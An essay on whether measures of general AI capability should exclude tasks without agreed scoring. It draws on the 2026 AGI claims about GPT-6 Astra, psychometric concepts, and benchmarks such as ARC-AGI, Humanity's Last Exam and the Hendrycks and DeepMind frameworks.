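# Should measures of general AI capability exclude tasks without agreed scoring?

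## The question, and what agreed scoring means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are at least as broad and strong as a person's. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years over what such a system would have to do and how anyone could tell. Part of the difficulty is scoring. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that must pass tests, have answers that anyone can check. On others, such as choosing a research direction, writing a novel or running a business, competent people may disagree about how good the same piece of work is. A measure of general ability could include both kinds of task or leave out those without an agreed score, and the choice affects what a claim to have built AGI means.

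Two executives made such claims in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

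Neither man named a test, and Huang gave no definition of AGI either. Brockman used one, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026): systems that are "generally smarter than humans". But an examiner could not work out from a phrase like that which tasks to set or how to mark them, and Brockman seems to accept this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the release, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, which never came.

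The AGI Society, a research association, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and found that no generally accepted empirical test of AGI exists. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI, because the field has no definition or "measurement construct" stable enough to support the judgement. In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that there would ever be a single test.

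Existing proposals mix checkable tasks with ones that people have to judge. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke, as Scientific American recalled in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A mechanic can inspect the car, but it is much less clear who would mark the office politics. A recent list of ten tasks from the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage has the same mixture. They would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. One task is to master a new video game within hours, where success can be measured by the game's score. Another is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Anyone who removed the judged tasks would need a new pass mark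 and a reason to think that the shorter list still tested for the same thing.

### Terms from the science of mental measurement

A task is a piece of work with a goal, some starting material and a product that someone can examine. A capability is what a system can do on tasks of some kind under stated conditions. Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performance, which can depend heavily on the conditions. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The marking was the same in both cases, but the scores describe different systems, and agreed scoring cannot settle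 which one people mean by "Astra".

Researchers in psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, have worked on similar problems in testing people for over a century, and four of their terms are useful here.

A construct is the attribute that a test's makers want to measure. Arithmetical ability is a construct, and a sheet of forty sums is one test of it. This distinction is easy to lose once a test becomes well known, because people start to treat the score as the attribute.

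Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. Suppose two examiners mark the same hundred essays without conferring. If they tend to give high marks to the same essays, most of the variation comes from differences between the essays, and a third examiner would probably give similar marks. If their marks are unrelated, most of the variation is measurement error.

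Validity is the degree to which scores support the conclusions drawn from them. A ruler gives nearly the same length for an adult's foot every time, so foot length is a very reliable measurement, but it is not a valid one for hiring an accountant. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was worried about the validity of AI tests when she said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that it is "really hard to know that we're measuring [what] we care about".

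A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many tests. Psychologists use one to summarise the pattern that people with large vocabularies also tend to do better than average at number puzzles and at mentally rotating shapes. If AI systems had a strong general factor that extended to judged tasks, scores on checkable tasks would largely predict performance on judged ones, and a test could omit judged tasks and lose little information. Whether AI systems have such a factor is an empirical question.

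Generality is also different from level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A rule about which tasks to count is primarily about breadth.

### Four grades of scoring

A task has agreed scoring when competent, independent judges reach nearly the same verdict on a piece of work. Such a task is scorable. The qualifications all do some work. Judges must be competent, because a random passer-by's opinion of a proof is no evidence against it. They must be independent, because people who confer may agree only out of politeness. And "nearly" leaves a threshold that somebody has to pick, so agreed scoring is a matter of degree. It seems most useful to divide the range into four grades:

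- Automatic check: a program or an answer key produces the verdict within seconds or minutes, and produces the same verdict on every run.
- Slow check: some event or measurement would settle the matter, but it takes months or years to arrive, or costs a great deal to obtain.
- Shared standard: nothing outside the judges settles the matter, but once they have a common marking guide and have practised on the same examples, their verdicts come close together.
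- Lasting disagreement: judges go on differing after they have shared a standard, seen the same evidence and talked it over, because they value different things or because nobody will ever observe the outcome that would decide between them.

A task is scorable if it has an automatic check or a shared standard, but not if disagreement about how to score it persists. When the check is slow, whether the task is scorable depends on the deadline. A company that must decide next month whether to release a model cannot use a result due in three years, so for that company the task has no agreed scoring. A historian looking back after ten years can score the same task. Any rule that excludes tasks without agreed scoring therefore depends on a deadline and a budget, and people who propose such rules should state both.

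AI tests have so far mostly used tasks that can be scored automatically or nearly so. Science News reported in 2025 that researchers had largely given AI models discrete problems with known answers, whereas people often have to work out what the problem is, whether it can be solved and when to give up.

### Five examples

A mathematician or AI system writes a formal proof in a language so strict that a program can check that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A recent example in the AGI Society's review is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reports that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and that Astra then translated it into formal language and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the review came out. A program like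 this can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and specialists who read it tend to agree, so the part that needs judgement is small and has a shared standard. Referees may need months to check a proof written in ordinary prose.

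A code change can also be checked automatically, though it is a weaker example of agreed scoring. Engineers usually run a set of tests on the changed program and accept the change only if they pass. Brockman told Stratechery about a team designing an OpenAI chip that relied heavily on automatic checks. About a month before a deadline, the team had a set of optimisations from one of OpenAI's models. The engineers knew the optimisations were correct but had not worked out what they did. They spent the month generating more instead of studying the ones they had, which they could do because they had written the design so that it could be verified. Software teams can rarely verify their work so well. Their tests cover only the faults that someone thought to look for, and a change can pass them all and still be too messy for the next engineer to follow. Reviewers who share a style guide can often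 agree on whether a change is messy, and whether it causes trouble becomes clear later. Coding still has agreed scoring when the question is whether the program now works, which is what coding benchmarks usually test.

A business plan belongs under the slow check because someone can say today which event would count as success, and no panel of judges has to interpret it. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang about AGI and proposed a test: whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang said that AGI had already arrived by this measure; Roytburg points out that his September post did not mention it. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a smaller case, a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The shop fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in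 its first four months.

Two bookkeepers would calculate the same loss from the shop's accounts. It is less clear how much of the loss reflects the AI system's ability, since many human owners lose money in their first four months and nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison. Luck affects a single venture so much that an evaluator would want to run dozens, which is expensive. A plan that nobody carries out never gets a result. An investor who must choose between two plans this week has to rely on opinion, so for that purpose judging a plan drops into the category of lasting disagreement.

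A short story is the hardest of the five to place, because it goes under the shared standard for only part of the quality range. Examination boards have long trained markers to agree about creative writing by giving them a guide and sample scripts that are already marked, then discussing any discrepancies. Markers trained this way can tell whether a story is coherent and whether it keeps to a set theme or length. This is enough to judge whether a system can write a competent story, but probably not enough to rank two very good ones. One editor may prefer restraint and another invention, and a marking guide that forced them to agree would impose one of the two tastes. The Oscar-caliber screenplay on Marcus and Brundage's list is at this upper end. An evaluator who excluded all creative writing would also exclude the part on which judges agree.

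People can disagree indefinitely about what advice to give on a moral dilemma. Suppose a woman asks whether to give up a job she loves and move across the country to look after her father, who was unkind to her as a child and is now ill. Two thoughtful advisers may accept all the same facts and still differ, because one gives more weight to family duty and the other to her freedom to live her own life. Further evidence would not settle their disagreement, and neither would waiting, since she will live through only one of the two choices. Nearly everyone agrees on some moral questions, such as whether to torture someone for fun, but that agreement is why they aren't called dilemmas. Even with a dilemma, judges can agree on how to score part of the advice, such as whether the adviser got the rules on carers' leave right and noticed that the woman has a brother who lives nearby.

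### Several grades within one job

Most paid work contains more than one of these grades. Axios reported that Astra built a 3D game in OpenAI's demonstration video. An automatic check can show whether the game runs without crashing. Checking whether it sells takes longer. Artists who have agreed on a visual style can judge whether the scenery matches it. People at a studio might never agree on whether the game should tempt children to spend money on extra lives, because people who know the sales figures equally well still disagree about what is fair to children.

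It is a mistake to sort whole occupations into scorable and unscorable ones. Excluding tasks without agreed scoring would keep some parts of game development and drop others, so a system could get full marks for "game development" even if no one had assessed whether its games were fun. The result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the job, and there is no natural point at which to stop dividing it.

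### What agreed scoring does not tell us

Agreed scoring is good evidence that a measure is reliable, but validity needs a separate argument because scorers can agree on a wrong answer. European physicians agreed for centuries that bleeding a patient was good for a fever, so a panel of them would have marked a student's treatment plan very consistently and still been wrong. Automatic checks have a similar weakness, since a set of tests with a gap in it will pass the same faulty program every time. Disagreement also does not prove that a question has no right answer. Geologists disagreed about continental drift for about half a century, though the continents were moving the whole time.

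How hard a task is to score is also a separate matter from how hard it is to do. Astra's results, as the AGI Society lists them, include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers office workflows. All three benchmarks have scoring rules, so the gap shows that some scorable tasks are much harder for Astra than advanced mathematics is. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, another column on Huxiu, takes the gap to show that Astra does well when rules are clear and answers verifiable, and often fails when goals are vague. That may well be true, but results from benchmarks that all have scoring rules cannot establish it. Other tasks are easy to do but hard to score. For example, most people manage to console a friend, but few would accept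 a stranger's score for how well they did it.

Ease of checking is also different from ease of training. Developers can use an automatic check to improve a model as well as to test it. In training on verifiable rewards, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training procedure makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. But an automatic check does not guarantee that a model can learn the task. Given the product of two enormous prime numbers, a computer can instantly check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but a model that never finds the right pair gives the training procedure nothing to reinforce. Models have also become fluent writers by learning from human prose and people's ratings, although no program can certify that a paragraph is well written. Checking and training are surely connected,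 and this matters for whether scorable tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, but the connection has to be shown for each task.

### Three things that exclusion can mean

People who want to leave out tasks without agreed scoring may have any of three proposals in mind.

Supporters of exclusion may want to define general capability as ability at tasks with agreed scoring. A system that gave terrible advice on every moral dilemma could then still count as fully general, because its bad advice would not be evidence against its generality.

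They may want to exclude the tasks only from the measure. On this view, general capability includes giving advice and planning a business, but the test samples only scorable tasks. Anyone who draws a conclusion about the untested part should then give some reason to think that the sample represents it, such as a strong general factor.

Or they may want evaluators to test both sorts of task, but report the judged ones separately or leave them out of the headline number. Something close to this happened at Astra's launch, whatever the motive. OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, on which experienced professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's. TechRepublic, in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, found that the launch materials did not mention GDPval, although OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically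 valuable work. Readers of the announcement therefore had no GDPval score to weigh against the others.

An argument for one of these proposals need not support the other two. A hospital might leave patients' pain out of its headline figure because pain ratings vary from one patient to the next while deaths are easy to count. That is a sensible reason to leave pain out of the figure, but a poor reason to stop asking patients about it and no reason to say that pain has nothing to do with health. Similarly, inconsistency among the judges of an AI's work is a reason to keep their marks out of an average, and the expense of hiring them may be a reason to run a cheaper test. Neither shows that judgement under disagreement is not part of general intelligence, which someone would have to argue in order to change the definition. A company could also decide that skill at persuading people is not part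 of general intelligence and still have excellent reasons to measure it before releasing a model.

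## Proposals that limit general capability to scorable tasks

None of the well-known proposals discussed below explicitly excludes tasks without agreed scoring from general capability. Researchers usually leave these tasks out without arguing against them. They pick tasks they can score because they want a usable test, or they write a formula that assumes every task has a score. Some of them have also warned that their test does not measure all of general intelligence, so it would be unfair to treat a test's contents as its makers' theory of intelligence.

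*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) comes closest to stating such a limit outright, though it concerns definitions of AGI rather than tasks. It offers a procedure for comparing definitions, and one of its five criteria is whether someone could turn the definition into "a test whose outcome competent parties would agree on". It includes this criterion because regulations, contracts and investments may depend on a yes-or-no verdict about whether AGI has arrived. The criterion applies agreed scoring to the definition as a whole and does not obviously require it for each task. A definition could include writing legal briefs, for example, and say how many experienced judges must approve them. According to Aguilera Briones, a definition with a low mark is poorly suited to settling claims but may still describe intelligence correctly. Someone who wanted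 early warning of danger would have reason to weigh the criteria differently.

### A formula that starts from a score

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a very broad definition in 2007. They called the quantity universal intelligence and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), over all environments μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

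- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations, along with a number called the reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
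- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 10-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that expected a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one would score about 0.100. An agent that expected 0.2 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score about 0.026.

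The formula excludes no subject matter, since a program could in principle generate an environment in which the agent must write novels or run a company. But every environment must specify its reward. To include novel-writing, someone would first have to decide what score each novel gets, and editors disagree about that.

Legg and Hutter assume only that each task has a score, not that judges agree on one. If two editors have different tastes, the formula can treat them as two environments and give the agent a score in each. The formula then doesn't represent the disagreement, but an evaluator who has to choose an editor still faces it. The editors would also have almost no weight in the agent's overall score. A program that reproduced a realistic editor would surely be longer than 100 bits, and an environment that takes 100 bits already has a weight of less than one part in a million trillion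 trillion.

No one can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes that Legg and Hutter accepted they had not produced a working test, and quotes their remark about "various practical challenges". According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of reference computer can make any software agent optimal. Two evaluators who chose different reference computers could therefore agree on every reward and still rank the same agents differently. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a more practical related test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. The AGI Society describes it as a measure of how agents adapt in interactive environments that a program generates, and those environments also supply the scores.

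### Tests with answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that subject experts around the world wrote to be difficult for AI models. The questions cover dozens of subjects, including the humanities, but the makers accepted only questions with agreed scoring. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), each question must have a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify, and a quick internet search must not be enough to answer it. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest have short answers that a program can compare with the answer key. The makers also filtered out questions that leading models of the time could already answer.

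These rules let in only part of each subject. A classicist could ask for a translation of a tombstone inscription but not whether a poem deserves its reputation, and a historian could ask who signed a treaty but not whether signing it was wise. The exam's makers accurately call it a closed-ended academic benchmark, and they cautioned that a high score would not by itself show that a system was an AGI. Their rules therefore don't imply that they think the excluded questions are irrelevant to intelligence. The exam is still hard under these rules, and the AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% with tools.

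The ARC-AGI tests are also scored automatically, but their designers give other reasons for what the tests leave out. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the series, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. In the first two versions of the test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The answer is correct only if every cell is correct.

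ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that skill at a particular task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can "buy" skill with enough training data. The foundation rejects the definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work for the same reason. The benchmark's designers therefore use only knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early in life. They leave out written English because it would favour systems trained on large amounts of text and people who know English. This requirement excludes writing a novel or a business plan, even if judges agree on how good the result is. Agreed scoring is convenient for ARC Prize, but the foundation does not give the lack of it as a reason for excluding any task. The formal version of Chollet's definition does, however, give every task a scoring function, as Legg and Hutter's does.

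ARC-AGI-3 is less like a school exam, because players have to work out the goal of each game as well as its rules. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tried its 135 small game-like environments on 458 people. The designers know each goal, so they can check automatically whether a player has reached it. They also count the player's actions and compare the number with the median for people who completed the level. A task can therefore have clear scoring even when its goal is unclear to the person or system taking the test, though vague instructions and a lack of agreed scoring often occur together in office work.

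When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that scores near the maximum would not prove that a system was an AGI. It repeated the warning in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, after Astra had used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. It explained that the environments have a narrow format, fixed rules and closed-ended goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The foundation is now exploring ways to evaluate open-ended innovation, which would be much harder to score than a game.

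### A hundred points for a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed recent attempt to measure AGI as a number. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to go together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

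| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

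Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth. They admit that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a system could score 90% while storing no new memories, which would badly impair it in practice. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

They describe the contents as "well-scoped tasks", and most of the examples have an answer that a reader could look up or work out. One question is what net force acts on an object moving at constant velocity, and another is who took credit for levitating a character in the film *Wicked*. Even the moral questions are clear-cut. A sample question is whether people would typically be angry to learn that someone had burned children for fun. One of the tests for this part of the score is whether the system exceeds 80% accuracy on a set of moral judgements with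 an answer key. Moral knowledge counts towards the total, but a system earns no credit on the specified test for good advice on a dilemma that divides thoughtful people.

The writing item, worth 3% of the total, covers sentences, paragraphs and essays. Sample tasks include writing a single sentence containing the words "ocean", "moon" and "tide", and an essay for or against remote work as the default for office jobs. A system can earn the full 3% by scoring at least 4 out of 6 on essay prompts from the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school, if it also passes checks for memorised answers and for sensitivity to small changes in the question. GRE markers follow a common guide, so the item has a shared standard. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get the full 3%, and a model that wrote far better than either would get the same mark.

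This ceiling is consistent with the definition. Most well-educated adults can't write a prizewinning novel, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing human-level AI, not a combination of the best abilities of all educated people. They also leave out specialised know-how of economic value, which presumably covers much of what it takes to run a business. So the hardest judged tasks are missing mainly because they demand more than a well-educated adult can do or belong to a particular trade. Excluding them for lack of agreed scoring would have much the same effect on the score, so their absence doesn't show that Hendrycks and colleagues think tasks without agreed scoring should be excluded.

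The restriction is only partial. The list gives 3% for generating images and short videos and 3% for a synthetic voice that sounds natural and keeps a conversation flowing. Together with writing, these make up 9% that depends fairly directly on someone's opinion of quality, and GPT-5 receives 7 of those 9 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their definition is neither a dataset nor an automatic test. They expect people to grade systems for themselves, publish different estimates, and decide whether another grader's judgement seems reasonable. Two careful graders could both follow the rules and give the same model 55% and 59%. The tasks may be narrow enough to keep such differences small, but the definition does not require graders to show that they agree.

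### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind published a similar framework in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

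Evaluators would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would combine the results for each faculty and calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the results. The simplest method would be to aggregate the marks from individual tasks, but they suggest that a statistical model that also accounts for the questions might be more informative. They also want evaluators to report the uncertainty in each result, including variation between repeated attempts.

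The framework sets five requirements for tasks. Each task should target a specific ability, stay secret until the test and pass an independent audit, and the tasks together should vary in difficulty and format. The framework does not require agreed scoring, and it permits open responses as well as multiple choice. However, calculating a system's percentile among the human participants requires scores. If markers cannot agree on how to score a social conversation, the system's percentile will depend on which markers the evaluator hired.

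Creativity comes closest to being excluded because it is hard to score. Burnell and colleagues note that people often define creative work as both novel and high in quality, but that quality is "highly subjective" and differs from field to field. They conclude that creativity may be hard to isolate and evaluate objectively. They propose testing abilities that contribute to it, such as producing a variety of distinct ideas, instead of making it an eleventh faculty. Another reason they mention is the argument that novelty and quality are general features of intelligent behaviour, in which case a separate faculty would count the same thing twice. They also insist that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system on the actual work it will do.

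In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied DeepMind's framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to design tests for five faculties in a Kaggle competition with $200,000 in prizes. One entrant chose planning and tested it with a staff-scheduling problem, because standard software can compute the best possible schedule. The entrant scored each model's schedule from 0 to 100 against that optimum, and reports in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) that the average across all models fell from 81.5 on the smallest schedules to 28.6 on the largest. This is a sensible way to test one kind of planning, but it leaves out planning a career or a research programme, for which no software can compute the best answer. One entry is weak evidence about the whole competition, but it shows how a broad faculty can become a scorable task when somebody has to build a test for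 it.

### Definitions that keep judged work

An earlier Google DeepMind proposal takes a different approach to scoring. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI", for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Legg co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 framework. Morris and colleagues want tests to resemble work that people value, including for social or artistic reasons, and say this may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate. They expect a good benchmark to include open-ended tasks that need qualitative evaluation, and they name creativity among the things it should measure.

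"Levels of AGI" does not include a finished benchmark, though, or explain how judges should place a poem at the 50th or 90th percentile. It also doesn't fix the proportion of tasks that a system must pass, suggesting only that it would be very high but probably below 100%. Judged tasks are easier to include in a definition than in a working test.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Much of that work consists of management, design and advice, so the definition includes tasks without agreed scoring. But because it requires only "most" work, a system could meet it through scorable work alone if such work made up more than half of the total. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value, although they could count indirectly by helping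 someone succeed as a chief executive. Aguilera Briones gives the charter only a middling mark for testability, because measuring most of the economy's work would be an enormous job and people would dispute the result.

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Employers already judge whether work is acceptable, often without a marking guide, so the test can rely on their judgement for tasks that lack agreed scoring. *how to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a similar test, the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs a piece of work that the AI system does not see in advance. The argument for using a judge is that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions, and that such a set covers only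 a narrow part of intelligence.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the two companies had a commercial reason to agree on how to tell. According to 2024 press reports cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, they had treated AGI as AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit. Accountants could eventually check that criterion, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which would have replaced the accounting test with the panel's judgement. The panel never had to make that judgement, and in April 2026 the companies revised the deal again. Microsoft's licence and OpenAI's payments now run to fixed dates,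 regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do.

### What exclusion does to a pass mark of eight

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's list of ten tasks is a concrete case because it has a pass mark. They wrote it for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Morris and colleagues discuss five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022. Four of them reappear in some form on the later list, but working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen does not.

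*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a study of which work AI could learn through reinforcement learning, offers a ten-point scale that helps sort tasks. A task gets 10 if a program can check the result with certainty. It gets 1 if only rare experts can judge it, they disagree, and there is no finished product for them to inspect. The bottom score combines two difficulties that can occur separately. Experts may disagree about a novel, for example, even though they can inspect the finished book. The table below therefore uses the four grades of scoring instead, and shortens the description of each task.

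| Task | Grade | How a verdict would come about |
|---|---|---|
| Master a new video game within hours | Automatic check | The game keeps score |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Automatic check | Tests show whether the program works, though they can miss faults |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into formal ones | Automatic check | A program checks the proof; a person confirms the statement |
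| Follow a new film, summarise it and answer questions about it | Shared standard | Viewers agree on the plot and on most motives |
| Do the same for a new novel | Shared standard | Readers agree on most answers |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Shared standard | Editors check the facts and use a guide for style |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Shared standard | Lawyers check the citations and mark the argument |
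| Make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery | Slow check | Other scientists test it and build on it over years |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Lasting disagreement | Juries vote |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Lasting disagreement | Academy members vote |

Some of these placements are disputable. A persuasive brief might belong lower, since lawyers can disagree about what will persuade a court. One could also argue that prizes give books and screenplays a shared standard, although a vote can produce a winner even when the voters disagree, and sometimes it produces none. In 2012 the Pulitzer jurors nominated three novels, but the board could not agree on one and awarded no fiction prize.

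If the evaluator can wait for the slow check, excluding tasks without agreed scoring removes the books and screenplays and leaves eight tasks. A pass mark of eight would then allow no failures, instead of the original two. The evaluator could instead keep the pass mark at 80%, which would require seven tasks (6.4 rounded up), and a system could then pass without making a scientific discovery.

An evaluator who needs a verdict by the end of 2027 probably has to remove the discovery task as well, since scientists often take many years to recognise that a result deserves a Nobel Prize. That would leave seven tasks, so a pass mark of eight would be impossible to reach. A pass mark of 80% would be six tasks, rounded up.

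Marcus and Brundage required a system to succeed at eight of ten tasks, but only seven of the tasks have agreed scoring by the deadline. A system that succeeded at all seven would still need to complete one of the three hardest tasks, which are writing an outstanding book, writing an outstanding screenplay, and making a major discovery. With those three tasks removed and a pass mark of six out of seven, a system could pass without doing any of them, even if it also failed at one of the remaining tasks, such as writing a decent obituary. That system would have scored six out of ten on the original list, two short of the pass mark.

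A stricter evaluator might accept only tasks that can be checked automatically. That would leave the video game, the program and the formal proofs, and a system that passed all three might still be unable to follow the plot of a film.

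## The case for exclusion: consistent scores and public checks

A test that a system can pass without being able to follow a film looks like a poor test of general ability. Someone might still prefer it, because everyone could agree on whether the system had passed. Supporters of exclusion could defend that preference with four premises:

1. A measure is useful only if independent observers reach the same verdict.
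2. Tasks without agreed scoring do not allow this.
3. Including such tasks adds error to the measure and lets interested parties declare success or failure at will.
4. What the measure loses by dropping them is small, or rises and falls with what it keeps.

If all four premises are true, measures of general capability should leave out tasks without agreed scoring. Without premise 4, the others would show only that judged tasks are awkward to measure, as many important things are. Premise 4 is a factual claim about how abilities correlate in AI systems, and it needs its own evidence. The other three depend more on what people want a measurement for.

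### Does a concept need a measurement?

The demand for a shared method of measurement has a respectable history in physics. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges failed at these pressures, and each time he broke his own record he needed a new way to measure pressure. He had also learned from Einstein that physicists had long talked about distant events happening "at the same time" without specifying how anyone would tell. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism.

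Bridgman thought that measuring length with a ruler and measuring it by timing a beam of light gave two different concepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Scientists could use one name for both as long as the two methods gave the same numbers wherever their ranges overlapped. A supporter of exclusion could similarly argue that capability measured with an answer key and capability measured by a panel of judges are two concepts, and that nobody should add the scores into one total before showing that the two methods agree.

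Psychology had its own version four years earlier, when Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test". Boring called this a narrow definition and a point of departure, to be used "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", though people often quote it as dogma. He also insisted that much of the mind lay outside it. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the army's intelligence tests, and he saw no conflict, because their knowledge and skill were special abilities that the tests did not measure. He wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence", which has a broader ordinary meaning. The same could be said of AGI, since a score on checkable tasks would mislead fewer people if it had a more technical name.

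Philosophers had largely rejected operationalism by the middle of the twentieth century, and three of their objections bear on AI tests. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, so nobody can ask whether it is a good one. If AGI meant a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 would be an AGI and ARC Prize's warning against that conclusion would make no sense. But people understand the warning, so they must mean more by AGI than the score.

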